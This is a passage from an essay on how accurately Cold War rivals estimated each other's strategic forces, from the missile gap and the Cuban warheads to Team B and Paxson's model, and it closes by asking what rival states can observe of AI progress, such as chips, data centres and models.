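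Each service's estimate also suited its budget. A high estimate of Soviet missiles justified a large American missile force, which the Air Force would own, while a low one left more money for the Army and Navy. Kaplan says that few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took the lowest estimates seriously, partly because the Army and Navy's motive was so obvious and partly because the head of naval intelligence had earlier refused to believe that the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb. Yet those estimates were the closest to the truth, so a reader who discounted them for bias would have reached a less accurate figure.

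The high estimates also circulated more widely than the low ones. RAND's strategists received only the Air Force's estimates. They tested whether their conclusions depended on the size of the Soviet force, much as the Net Evaluation Subcommittee did with its high and low cases. They assumed an attack by 150 or 250 ICBMs and thought this was cautious, not knowing that some agencies expected 50. One of these strategists, Albert Wohlstetter, published an influential article in January 1959 arguing that a surprise attack might destroy the American bomber force on the ground. He insisted that comparing numbers of missiles was irrelevant, but Kaplan counters that his argument relied on the same pessimistic estimates.

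### Aircraft, satellites and an agent

The U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 80,000 feet, gave the United States its first good view of the test range. A U-2 following a railway line across Kazakhstan photographed the range in the distance on 5 August 1957, and another flew directly over it later that month. The pictures helped analysts work out what a launch site needed, including the railway. But each flight covered only a strip of the Soviet Union, and Moscow could treat it as a provocation. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months in the middle of the controversy. On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers set out to photograph, among other places, the suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Soviet defences shot him down before he reached them, and the overflights ended.

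In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, according to Bird and Bird, although the pictures were much less sharp. The December mission covered an ICBM site for the first time, and by the summer of 1961 analysts had identified two ICBM complexes. More importantly, many suspected sites turned out to have no missiles or to be in an early stage of construction.

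An intelligence service can rarely prove that something does not exist. Corona satellites came close to ruling out hidden Soviet ICBM launchers because the launchers had to stand near railways, which limited the area to search, and each site took 18 to 24 months to build, so a satellite that missed one under cloud would have other chances to see it. A service looking for an unreleased AI model has neither a limited area to search nor a long construction period in which to find it.

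Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for Britain and the United States, told his handlers at their first meeting in April 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a tremendous ICBM programme when hardly any programme existed. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because its whole economy served such goals. A footnote in the June estimate gives a very similar report from an unnamed source. Parkinson and Potter judge that Penkovsky's word alone could not have settled the matter. An agent may be lying or misinformed, and he had not counted launchers. But he gave analysts a reason to believe that the empty photographs reflected the state of Soviet forces and not merely the limits of the cameras.

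In October 1960 a missile exploded on its launch pad at the test range and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and many others. Analysts gradually worked out that it was a new type of ICBM, and test flights in early 1961 confirmed this. Moscow had little reason to deploy its cumbersome first ICBM widely if a better one was on the way.

On 21 September 1961 the agencies announced "a sharp downward revision" in their estimate. They now believed that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States, and that the number would not rise much in the coming months. Even this was too high. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided sometime in 1958 to deploy only a small force of the first missile. Analysts could not infer that decision from the successful tests, and they had kept projecting a larger force. Corona photographs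 could correct the count once the launchers failed to appear, but they could not have revealed Khrushchev's decision when he made it.

### Khrushchev's bluff and the Berlin crisis

Khrushchev had encouraged the error. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for West Berlin, a Western-held enclave deep inside East Germany. In February 1959 he declared that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". By June CIA analysts had accepted the claim. In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, Horelick and Rush (1965) treat such claims as a deliberate attempt to deceive the West for political gain, and compare what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could have done.

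The bluff carried little risk as long as nobody could check it, but it did not win Khrushchev Berlin. NATO's governments stayed united, and his six-month deadline passed without result. The bluff also helped the people in Washington who wanted more missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense under Kennedy, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986) that the Air Force first spoke of several thousand Minuteman ICBMs and then asked for two thousand. The administration, which by then knew that the gap had never existed, settled on one thousand.

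Khrushchev renewed his demands over Berlin in June 1961, with a deadline at the end of the year, and on 13 August East Germany began to seal the border inside the city. The best record of what Washington believed then is a paper for the President that the CIA's acting director sent to the White House on 6 September. Cabell (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61*, reported that an estimate of 50 to 100 Soviet launchers was "probably too high". Moscow was conducting its foreign policy from a weaker position than it had implied.

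Kennedy could take little comfort from that, because the paper also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe, and 20 divisions with more than 5,000 tanks in East Germany. The CIA was much surer of these forces than of the ICBMs. Soviet missiles, bombers and submarines together remained a grave threat to American cities, which fits the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's finding that even a badly weakened Soviet force could kill tens of millions.

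An accurate count of a weak rival's forces could also make a crisis more dangerous by tempting the other side to attack. In the same week, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, sent Kennedy's military adviser an outline for a small surprise attack on Soviet nuclear bases. Planners could consider such an attack because there seemed to be so few bases to hit. The outline was one of several options for a war over Berlin, and Kennedy never ordered the attack. But if the American government had believed the Soviets had 200 launchers, it would have found the idea much less plausible.

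### The Gilpatric speech

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric compared American and Soviet forces in a speech to businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia. In the long extracts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he listed 600 American heavy bombers, many more medium ones, and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds, but gave no figure for Soviet ICBMs. More importantly, he said that after absorbing a surprise attack, the United States could still strike back with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first.

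Gilpatric said in 1986 that the speech was meant to show Moscow that the administration would meet any threat to Berlin, and to persuade allies to accept a strategy that relied more on conventional forces. Several senior officials worked on the text, and Kennedy read it in advance. According to a letter from Columbia University's School of International Affairs, now held by the National Library of Medicine, American officials also gave detailed briefings to NATO governments, including some they knew Soviet agents had penetrated. The writer sums up the message to Moscow as "we know what you have".

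Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. He now learned that the Americans knew too and wanted him to know it. The true balance became common knowledge, in the sense used earlier, so his bluff could no longer work.

Bird and Bird write that the September estimate exposed Khrushchev's deception just as the Berlin crisis was reaching its peak. It is difficult to credit Gilpatric's speech with ending the crisis, because Khrushchev had dropped his year-end deadline on 17 October, four days before the speech. American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a Berlin checkpoint on 27 October, six days after it, and on 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear weapon ever tested. Khrushchev may have learned of the new estimate earlier, since the columnist Joseph Alsop had published its main finding in *The Washington Post* on 25 September. But the Berlin Wall had also given him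 a reason to relax by stopping the flight of East Germans to the West, which was his most urgent problem.

Some historians and former officials believe that exposing the bluff led to a worse crisis. In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba, where American reconnaissance again missed a good deal. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief in 1961, later argued that the Soviet leaders could not accept an inferiority that both sides now acknowledged, and that putting medium-range missiles in Cuba was the quickest and cheapest way to reduce it. The Soviet Union had plenty of those missiles but very few ICBMs.

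The argument is plausible, but Khrushchev had other motives. In his memoirs he said his main purpose was to defend Cuba, and he mentioned the balance of power as a further benefit. The United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba in 1961 and was still trying to overthrow its government. It was also putting missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. Half a year passed between the speech and the decision. The Soviet inferiority was real, so Khrushchev would have had some reason to repair it even if Gilpatric had said nothing, though after the autumn of 1961 he could no longer pretend it did not exist.

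### The charge that later forecasts ran too low

After 1961 American agencies could count Soviet ICBMs well, but they were worse at forecasting. In an October 1963 estimate that the State Department has published, they had identified 18 complexes with about 220 launchers in various stages of construction, and judged that 105 to 120 were operational. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963), the agencies saw no sign that Moscow was trying to match American numbers. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,527 operational ICBM launchers, according to an estimate available from The Black Vault, a collection of declassified documents, while the United States had 1,054.

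Wohlstetter made this charge more generally in the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He compared the forecasts that American defence secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with the forces that the Soviet Union went on to deploy. Most forecasts had been too low, often even at the top of their range. He argued that this record ruled out the popular theory that exaggerated American fears had driven an arms race.

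Critics answered that he had started his comparison just after the missile gap and so left out the worst overestimates. They also objected that he had counted launchers and bombers, when some of the largest American errors concerned what Soviet weapons could do. For example, officials in the 1960s feared a nationwide Soviet missile defence that never appeared. Another reply is that five-year forecasts cover decisions the rival may not have made yet. These replies narrow the charge but don't refute it, because the forecasts of ICBM numbers were too low for several years running and the analysts were slow to adjust.

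The next error was an overestimate. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was fitting missiles with several warheads each and adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some intelligence projections put the Soviet force at as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. At 500 a year, it would have gained about 5,000 in a decade. The force never reached half the projected number.

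Analysts made one large overestimate without good photographs, then an underestimate and another overestimate with them. Satellites showed what existed and what was under construction, which gave perhaps two years' notice, but they could not show what a government would decide to build after that. Being able to count a rival's forces therefore offers limited reassurance. A government considering a preventive attack worries about how strong its rival will be in five or ten years, which it could not learn even from a perfect count of today's launchers.

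### The 1983 war scare

Counting launchers also did not show what a rival meant to do with them. According to Cabell's paper of September 1961, the CIA did not expect military activity to give conclusive evidence of a Soviet attack, except perhaps late in a crisis, since most signs would also be "consistent with an intention to deter or to defend if attacked". Soviet intelligence still tried to find such evidence twenty years later.

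In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ordered a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that officers had instructions to count the windows lit at night at the Ministry of Defence and the cars outside government buildings, and to note where senior officials were travelling and whether the authorities were collecting more blood from donors.

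Every item on the list was observable, and a real attack might well have produced some of them. But office lights also stay on when people work late on budgets, and blood drives also follow road accidents. According to Gordievsky, many officers did not believe that an attack was coming. They reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them, so Moscow's file of signs kept growing.

If the operation had a most dangerous moment, it came in November 1983. US-Soviet relations were already very bad. Soviet pilots had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany, a few minutes' flight from Soviet territory. NATO then held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons at the end of an imagined conventional war. Soviet commanders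 put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, learned of unusual Soviet activity but advised against raising the American alert level in response, and the exercise ended on schedule.

American officials disagreed about how frightened Moscow had been. In 1984 the intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of war and that much of their alarm was propaganda against the new missiles. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts with access to secret files, criticised that judgment as too confident. The board thought the United States might unknowingly have put relations on a "hair trigger".

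Historians remain divided. Simon Miles and Vojtech Mastny, who have worked in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, found little sign that leaders there expected an attack, and some senior Soviet officers later said they had recognised Able Archer as an exercise. Others give more weight to the aircraft alerts and to Gordievsky's reports. The most important Russian files are still closed. The available evidence that some Soviet forces took real precautions is much stronger than the evidence that Moscow came close to launching its missiles.

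The missile gap was an American miscount of Soviet missiles, which better photographs corrected. Soviet leaders in 1983, whatever they believed, had not miscounted. They had to judge what visible preparations were for, and observing more of them could make a mistake worse, because an exercise designed to look like the approach to nuclear war produces many of the same signs. The Pershing II missiles posed the same difficulty. NATO had announced in 1979 that it would deploy 108 of them, so Moscow knew the number four years in advance but still had to guess whether they were meant to deter a war or to start one.

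## Cold War capabilities that reconnaissance missed

Satellite photographs showed in September 1961 that the missile gap did not exist. Thirteen months later, American aircraft found Soviet missiles in Cuba while crews were still building the launch sites. Yet the US Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended an invasion without knowing that the defenders had 98 battlefield nuclear warheads. Governments also misjudged research programmes they could not see inside and weapons they could count but not test. The premise that rivals could count each other's main forces must be consistent with these cases too.

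### Cuba in October 1962

A U-2 photographed medium-range missile sites in western Cuba on 14 October 1962. Analysts recognised the missile from Corona pictures of the same type in the Soviet Union, and manuals that Penkovsky had copied helped them judge how soon each site could fire. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a monograph for the Association of Former Intelligence Officers, Heitchue (2022) thinks they did this well. The CIA concluded that all six sites could have fired some missiles by 28 October, and the Soviet commander reported that all 24 of his launchers were ready on the 27th.

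But American intelligence detected no nuclear warheads. The National Security Archive (2013) used Soviet military documents to count 98 tactical warheads, which were for use against troops and ships near the battlefield, in addition to the warheads for the longer-range missiles.

| | What American intelligence knew during the crisis | What the Soviet Union had sent |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-range missiles | Where the sites were, and roughly when they could fire | 24 launchers, 36 warheads |
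| Luna short-range rockets | A launcher, in photographs from 25 October | 12 warheads |
| FKR cruise missiles | Analysts took them for non-nuclear coastal-defence missiles | 80 warheads |
| IL-28 bombers | Aircraft, some still in crates | 42 aircraft, 6 nuclear bombs |
| Troops | An estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 on 22 October | 41,902 |
| Submarines | Four | Four, each with a nuclear torpedo |

The Luna and the IL-28 could carry nuclear or conventional weapons, so a photograph of the launcher or the aircraft did not show which kind it carried. Sources disagree about whether analysts identified the FKR correctly. Heitchue writes that they did, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's report of 29 October, as summarised in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, mentions only cruise missiles for coastal defence. The National Security Archive also writes that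 American planners assumed the warheads for the medium-range missiles were in Cuba, whereas Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that Secretary of Defense McNamara and other officials did not believe they had arrived.

The US estimate of Soviet troops in Cuba stayed wrong for longer. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis at the State Department, traced the official figure in an article covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Scholars Shed New Light on Cuban Missile Crisis*. It rose from 4,500 on 3 October 1962 to between 12,000 and 16,000 on 19 November, and reached 22,000 only in early 1963. That February, the State Department's *Report prepared for the Executive Committee* still estimated that 17,000 remained after 5,000 to 6,000 had left.

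Task Force W, the part of the CIA that ran covert operations against Cuba, had apparently come much closer. One of its officers recalled that in September 1962 it had estimated 45,000 to 50,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba. Nobody has established what became of that estimate. Heitchue reports that the scholars James Blight and David Welch suggested the analysts saw the mission they expected to see, one to train Cubans.

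Soviet planners had worked hard to keep the deployment secret. According to a CIA study of Soviet deception, a colonel with good handwriting wrote out the plan so that no secretary would have to type it, and for months Moscow sent no messages about it, even in code.

### The invasion with and without the warheads

On 27 October, the Joint Chiefs recommended air strikes and an invasion. By 2 November, Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles, but American generals doubted that he would. In a memorandum to Kennedy that day, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the invasion plan "adequate and feasible" and estimated about 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days if nobody used nuclear weapons. He knew about the Luna launcher and accepted that warheads for it might be in Cuba, but he thought their use unlikely and had no experience from which to estimate the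 losses if he was wrong.

Soviet documents show that the landing force would have met at least four times as many Soviet troops as the 22 October estimate allowed for. Heitchue cites the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who judged that the 12 Lunas could have destroyed any American beachhead and that a single FKR cruise missile could have wrecked an aircraft carrier group. Some of these missiles were 15 miles from the American naval base at Guantánamo. General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, later wrote that the defenders were outmatched ten to one in conventional arms and could have repelled a massive assault only with tactical nuclear weapons.

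It is less certain that Soviet officers would have fired their tactical nuclear weapons. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said that commanders had oral permission to use them against a landing. The written order survives only as an unsigned draft, and on 27 October Moscow forbade any use without its approval. But the officers could physically fire the weapons without a code from Moscow, and the National Security Archive concludes that in all likelihood they would have used them in a first salvo. That conclusion seems too confident given the ban, but an American president who ordered the invasion would have been relying on Soviet officers to obey the ban while under bombardment and perhaps cut off from Moscow.

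Kennedy did not know about the warheads, but this did not cause a war because he never ordered the invasion. It may even have made a settlement easier. Heitchue reports the argument that Kennedy could hardly have promised not to invade Cuba if he had known that a Soviet army with nuclear weapons might stay there. His ignorance would have become dangerous if he had chosen to attack. Because the weapons were kept secret, they also did nothing to deter the invasion they were sent to defeat.

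A more dangerous mistake occurred at sea. US Navy listening stations located Soviet submarines from radio transmissions that lasted less than a second, and naval analysts worked out that only four were heading for Cuba. Nobody on the American side knew that each carried a nuclear torpedo. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the submarines to the surface. On 27 October, according to the National Security Archive, the captain of one of them, B-59, came very close to using his nuclear torpedo because he believed he was under attack. Heitchue more cautiously writes that the captains may have briefly considered arming the torpedoes. Either way, the Navy had counted the submarines correctly but took a risk it would probably have avoided if it had known how they were armed.

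### The Soviet atomic bomb

On 24 August 1949 the CIA repeated its forecast that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one five days later. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecast back to October 1946, when analysts expected a bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. Their dates became more precise but less accurate as they studied the question further. The 1948 estimate, available in the Atomic Archive as *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, describes even mid-1950 as only remotely possible. According to War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never succeed.

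The CIA's analysts based their estimate of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb mainly on its uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the country had little good ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up the best supplies elsewhere. The analysts assumed that a shortage would slow the Soviet programme, and they judged its likely pace from the American project. But Soviet engineers were already using poorer ore from the Urals, some of it only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. They also had help from captured German scientists and espionage, and they knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible.

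Some strong evidence contradicted the forecast. An informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of highly purified calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no known use in such quantities except to extract uranium metal from its ore, and the shipments implied that the Soviet Union might be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported the informant's figures. The analysts noticed that 60 tons a month was far more than their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves allowed, but they kept the estimate and concluded that the programme must be going badly.

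This makes the 1949 Soviet atomic test weaker evidence that research is invisible than it first appears. The laboratories were closed to outsiders, but the programme needed bulk materials, and an informant could count the railway wagons, although the analysts trusted the wrong number. Counting materials could also mislead. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that the CIA knew the Soviet Union could make heavy water on a large scale, but not that Soviet scientists had chosen graphite, the other substance suitable for a plutonium reactor.

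The explosion was much easier to detect. According to the National Security Archive, an American weather aircraft on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up the first sign of it on 3 September. On 9 September, the Director of Central Intelligence, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific (Burr 2019). Hillenkoetter later denied that the agencies had been surprised, since their forecast was only a few months off. That was true of the earliest date they had given, but the date they considered most probable was off by almost four years. No crisis was under way, so the surprise influenced what the United States built, and within five months Truman had decided to develop the hydrogen bomb.

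### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons programme did not require tests that could be detected over the Pacific. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons and then expanded its work on them, much of it in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but equipment for growing anthrax for a weapon looks much like equipment for growing bacteria for a vaccine.

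In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but some outside experts, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official explanation plausible. Meselson and his colleagues could not visit the city until the early 1990s, when they plotted where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

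Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a much larger effort than Western analysts had thought likely. British and American officials who visited the institutes in 1991 still met with denials. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. Some of his claims remain disputed, but the programme almost certainly employed tens of thousands of people.

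A state could therefore conceal the scale and purpose of a very large research programme for more than fifteen years. This is a serious exception to the first premise, but it is little evidence about crises, because neither side's decisions in any confrontation are known to have depended on these weapons.

### Accuracy and multiple warheads

Nuclear strategists had a more regular problem with quality, because they were trying to compare forces that satellites had already counted. For an attack on missile silos, a warhead's accuracy mattered more than its explosive power. Analysts measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads will land. Paxson (1975), in *Computers and Strategic Advantage*, a RAND report by one of the authors of the SAFE retrospective, gives a standard formula for a large warhead's power against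 such targets, where Y is its yield in megatons:

power = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Halving the miss distance makes a warhead four times as powerful by this measure. Getting the same improvement from a bigger explosion would take eight times the yield.

Photographs of a silo could not show how accurate the missile inside was. American sensors could track a Soviet missile test and record roughly where the warhead landed, but analysts had to infer the exact aim point and could be badly wrong. In 1985 the American press reported that the CIA had sharply lowered its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the missiles behind the fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy American silos.

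Multiple warheads made launcher counts less useful. Flight tests showed how many warheads a type of missile could release, but not how many a particular missile in its silo carried. Paxson describes the confusion this caused in 1972, when the US Senate debated whether an arms agreement left the two sides equal. The Soviet Union would have 1,618 ICBM launchers against 1,054 American ones. The United States had about twice as many warheads, but Soviet missiles could lift about four times the weight. Senators treated one 16-megaton warhead as equal to four of one megaton, although another common rule made it equal to 6.3. They also found no way to quantify the American lead in technology, which the Nixon administration's case depended on. Senator Henry Bellmon pointed out that the lead would shrink over the next five years, and asked how anyone would then calculate equality.

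Satellites had given the senators fairly good counts of the launchers. They still could not agree on who was ahead.

### Secret tracking of Soviet submarines

One important American capability was finding weapons that were supposed to be hidden. Soviet missile submarines of the 1960s had to sail far into the Atlantic, passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, before their missiles could reach the United States. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* explains how the US Navy used this route to track them. At a certain depth, temperature and pressure bend sound waves back and forth so that they travel hundreds of miles with little loss. The Navy listened through microphones on the seabed and directed its own submarines towards a Soviet boat, which they could then follow, sometimes for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with boats they were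 following.

Outside experts thought a navy could not secretly trail missile submarines on a large scale. The physicist Richard Garwin called it inconceivable that one could do this to a whole fleet for long. Anyone who relied on such judgments and counted the missile tubes at sea would have concluded that the Soviet Union had a secure means of retaliation, but the United States might have been able to sink many of the submarines before they fired.

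In the 1970s new Soviet submarines carried longer-range missiles and could stay near home, protected by the Soviet fleet. The U.S. Navy had to adapt, but Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that he still knew exactly where the Soviet boats were. Such recollections should be treated with some caution because they come from people who ran the effort, and much of the record is still secret. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* also takes no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time, and the submarines were only one part of the Soviet force.

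Moscow learned something of the danger to its submarines from a spy ring inside the US Navy, and Soviet behaviour suggests that it took the threat seriously. Before that, it knew how many of its submarines were at sea but not how many were being followed.

### Team B and the missing detection system

American analysts worried that the Soviet Union might have a similar secret. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts challenge the intelligence agencies' estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, came to be called Team B. The agencies had found no Soviet system able to track American missile submarines across the oceans. Team B noted how much the Soviet Union had spent on the problem and found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have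 deployed a system that did not rely on sound and that American intelligence had failed to recognise.

Part of this argument is correct, though critics have often ridiculed it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst begins by giving a 60 per cent chance to a Soviet system that uses sound, 10 per cent to one that uses some other method, and 30 per cent to no system at all. A search that would certainly have found a sound-based system then finds nothing. The analyst should rule out that system and keep the other two possibilities in the same proportion. The chance of an unknown method rises from 10 to 25 per cent, so Team B was right that the failed search made it more likely. But the chance that there is no system rises from 30 to 75 per cent. Team B could favour the unknown method only if it had assumed from the start that Moscow almost certainly had some system.

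Failing to find a system is stronger evidence that it does not exist when the search was likely to detect it. If an analyst starts with a 50 per cent probability that the system exists, and the search would detect a real one nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 9 per cent. If the search would detect it one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 47 per cent.

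The argument that a lack of sightings does not prove a lack of weapons was wrong about Soviet ICBMs in 1961 but right about warheads in Cuba, because satellites would probably have found a large force of launchers, while a warhead fits in a van. The Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan told Fidel Castro that even inspectors on the ground would find it practically impossible to locate the warheads. Taylor was therefore right not to treat the lack of sightings as proof that the warheads were absent, though he then gave them too little weight.

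The analyst also has to estimate how likely a search is to find its target, if the target exists, before looking at the result, ideally by checking how often similar searches have found things known to exist. Otherwise the analyst can treat every photograph that shows nothing as proof that the target is well hidden, as Air Force intelligence did during the missile gap.

Team B's suggestion has not held up. The Soviet Union did work on ways to detect submarines without sound, and some of its own submarines carried sensors for detecting another boat's wake. But no evidence has emerged that it could use these methods to threaten the American missile submarine fleet.

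### Paxson's model of technology and numbers

Paxson tried to supply the number the Senate had lacked. The question had become urgent because the Soviet Union was acquiring Western computers. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, describes how Soviet industry copied the IBM 360 while the state bought or stole other machines. In March 1974 the Nixon administration allowed sales of faster computers but tightened the checks after delivery, which included Western inspectors based in the Soviet Union. The inspectors could examine the machines, but an official panel warned in 1976 that the greater danger was the know-how Soviet engineers would gain by running them, which no inspector could measure.

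Paxson asked how a transfer of computer technology would affect the strategic balance if a treaty fixed the number of weapons. He combined each side's missiles, submarines and bombers into standard units. The United States had 1,000 units with six warheads each, and the Soviet Union had 1,500 units with three warheads each. Each Soviet warhead had three times the yield of an American one, so an American and a Soviet unit had about the same explosive strength.

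He then gave each side a level of military technology, starting from 1 in 1950, and assumed that a missile's miss distance shrinks in proportion as the level rises. Power against silos depends on the square of the miss distance, so each unit's power equals the square of its technology level. At the end of 1974 the sum was:

- United States: 1,000 × 1.46² ≈ 2,130
- Soviet Union: 1,500 × 1.19² ≈ 2,120

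A lead of less than a quarter in technology made up for a Soviet advantage of half as many units again.

Between 1974 and 1982 each side could replace old units with new ones. New American units would have a level of 2.36, and each would add 3.44 points of power. New Soviet units would reach only 1.68 without outside help, and each would add 1.41 points. With 1974 American technology, they would reach 2.09 and add 2.93 points each. The table shows how much of its force each side modernises if the two end up equal in 1982. The middle row and the last column follow from Paxson's equations.

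| Technology in new Soviet units | Level | US force modernised | Soviet force modernised | Power of each side in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, without help | 1.68 | 33% | 54% | About 3,260 |
| American, of 1972 | 1.86 | 62% | 69% | About 4,240 |
| American, of 1974 | 2.09 | 95% | 74% | About 5,390 |

Every row still has 1,000 American units and 1,500 Soviet ones. When the Soviet Union has the technology of 1974, the United States spends almost three times as much as it otherwise would, the Soviet Union spends 1.75 times as much, and the two sides remain equal. Paxson's summary describes this as the case in which Soviet technology reaches the American level, but new American units are still ahead, at 2.36 against 2.09. If the levels were the same, the United States would replace all 1,000 units and still face a Soviet advantage of nearly 20 per cent.

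These percentages depend on Paxson's assumptions about what each side wanted as well as on arithmetic, since the two sides would also stay equal if neither modernised anything. He assumed that Soviet leaders wanted twice as much power as the Americans, that American leaders would find that ratio catastrophic, and that both disliked the cost. Each side then chose the best response to the other. The results depend heavily on how much he assumed Soviet leaders would pay for superiority.

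Both sides in the model also know each other's technology. Paxson did not work out what would happen if the United States were wrong about Soviet technology, but his figures allow the calculation. Suppose the United States modernises 33 per cent of its force, expecting the Soviet Union to modernise 54 per cent with unaided Soviet technology. The Soviet Union does modernise 54 per cent, but secretly builds the new units with American technology of 1974. An American analyst would count as many new units as forecast and conclude that the two sides were equal, when the Soviet Union was nearly 40 per cent ahead. In practice, flight tests would probably have revealed some of the improvement.

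Paxson acknowledged that his growth rates, which he based on his long experience with weapons, were "not empirically justified or perhaps even justifiable", and that his account of what the two governments wanted was intuitive. He also acknowledged that the ratio left out defences, reliability and command, although better computers would improve all three. If 80 per cent of American missiles worked and only 60 per cent of Soviet ones did, the balance would change greatly. Above all, he warned against using the ratio to predict the result of a nuclear war. He meant it to represent how officials thought about the balance when they negotiated and bought weapons.

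A hidden Soviet lead of 40 per cent might have mattered less in a crisis than in negotiations, because even a badly reduced Soviet force could have devastated American cities, according to the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's figures.

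## What outsiders can and cannot see of AI progress

US senators arguing about strategic equality in 1972 agreed on how many launchers each side had, but governments comparing their AI have no similar agreed count to start from. A rival state can count much of the hardware and test any model it can access, but for the rest it depends on spies, leaks and whatever developers choose to publish. The argument's second premise, that rivals cannot estimate each other's AI progress as well as the superpowers estimated missiles, is much truer of some ingredients of that progress than of others. The delays and errors in the table are rough estimates.

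| Ingredient | What a rival state can learn | Delay | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Official sales, and how many a known site could hold | Months | Large for smuggled or stockpiled chips |
| Data centres and power | Location, size and electricity supply | Days for a picture, with a year or more of warning during construction | Small for capacity, large for purpose |
| Staff and publications | Who works where, and the methods they publish | Months | Hard to judge, since people stop publishing for many reasons |
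| Released models | Performance on any test the rival cares to run | Days or weeks | Moderate, and larger for work that is hard to score |
| Algorithms | Whatever researchers publish, leak or lose to spies | Unpredictable | Large |
| Internal models | Whatever the developer discloses or its staff leak | Weeks to months, or until use | Large |

### Chips, data centres and power

Training a frontier model takes a building full of chips, and the building is about as easy to photograph as a Soviet missile complex. Analysts can estimate its capacity from the substations, cooling equipment and generators around it. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, published aerial pictures of a Memphis data centre run by Elon Musk's company xAI. They showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15, and thermal images showed 33 of the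 35 giving off heat. An intelligence service with satellites could have learned as much within days, but pictures of the building could not show what the chips inside were computing.

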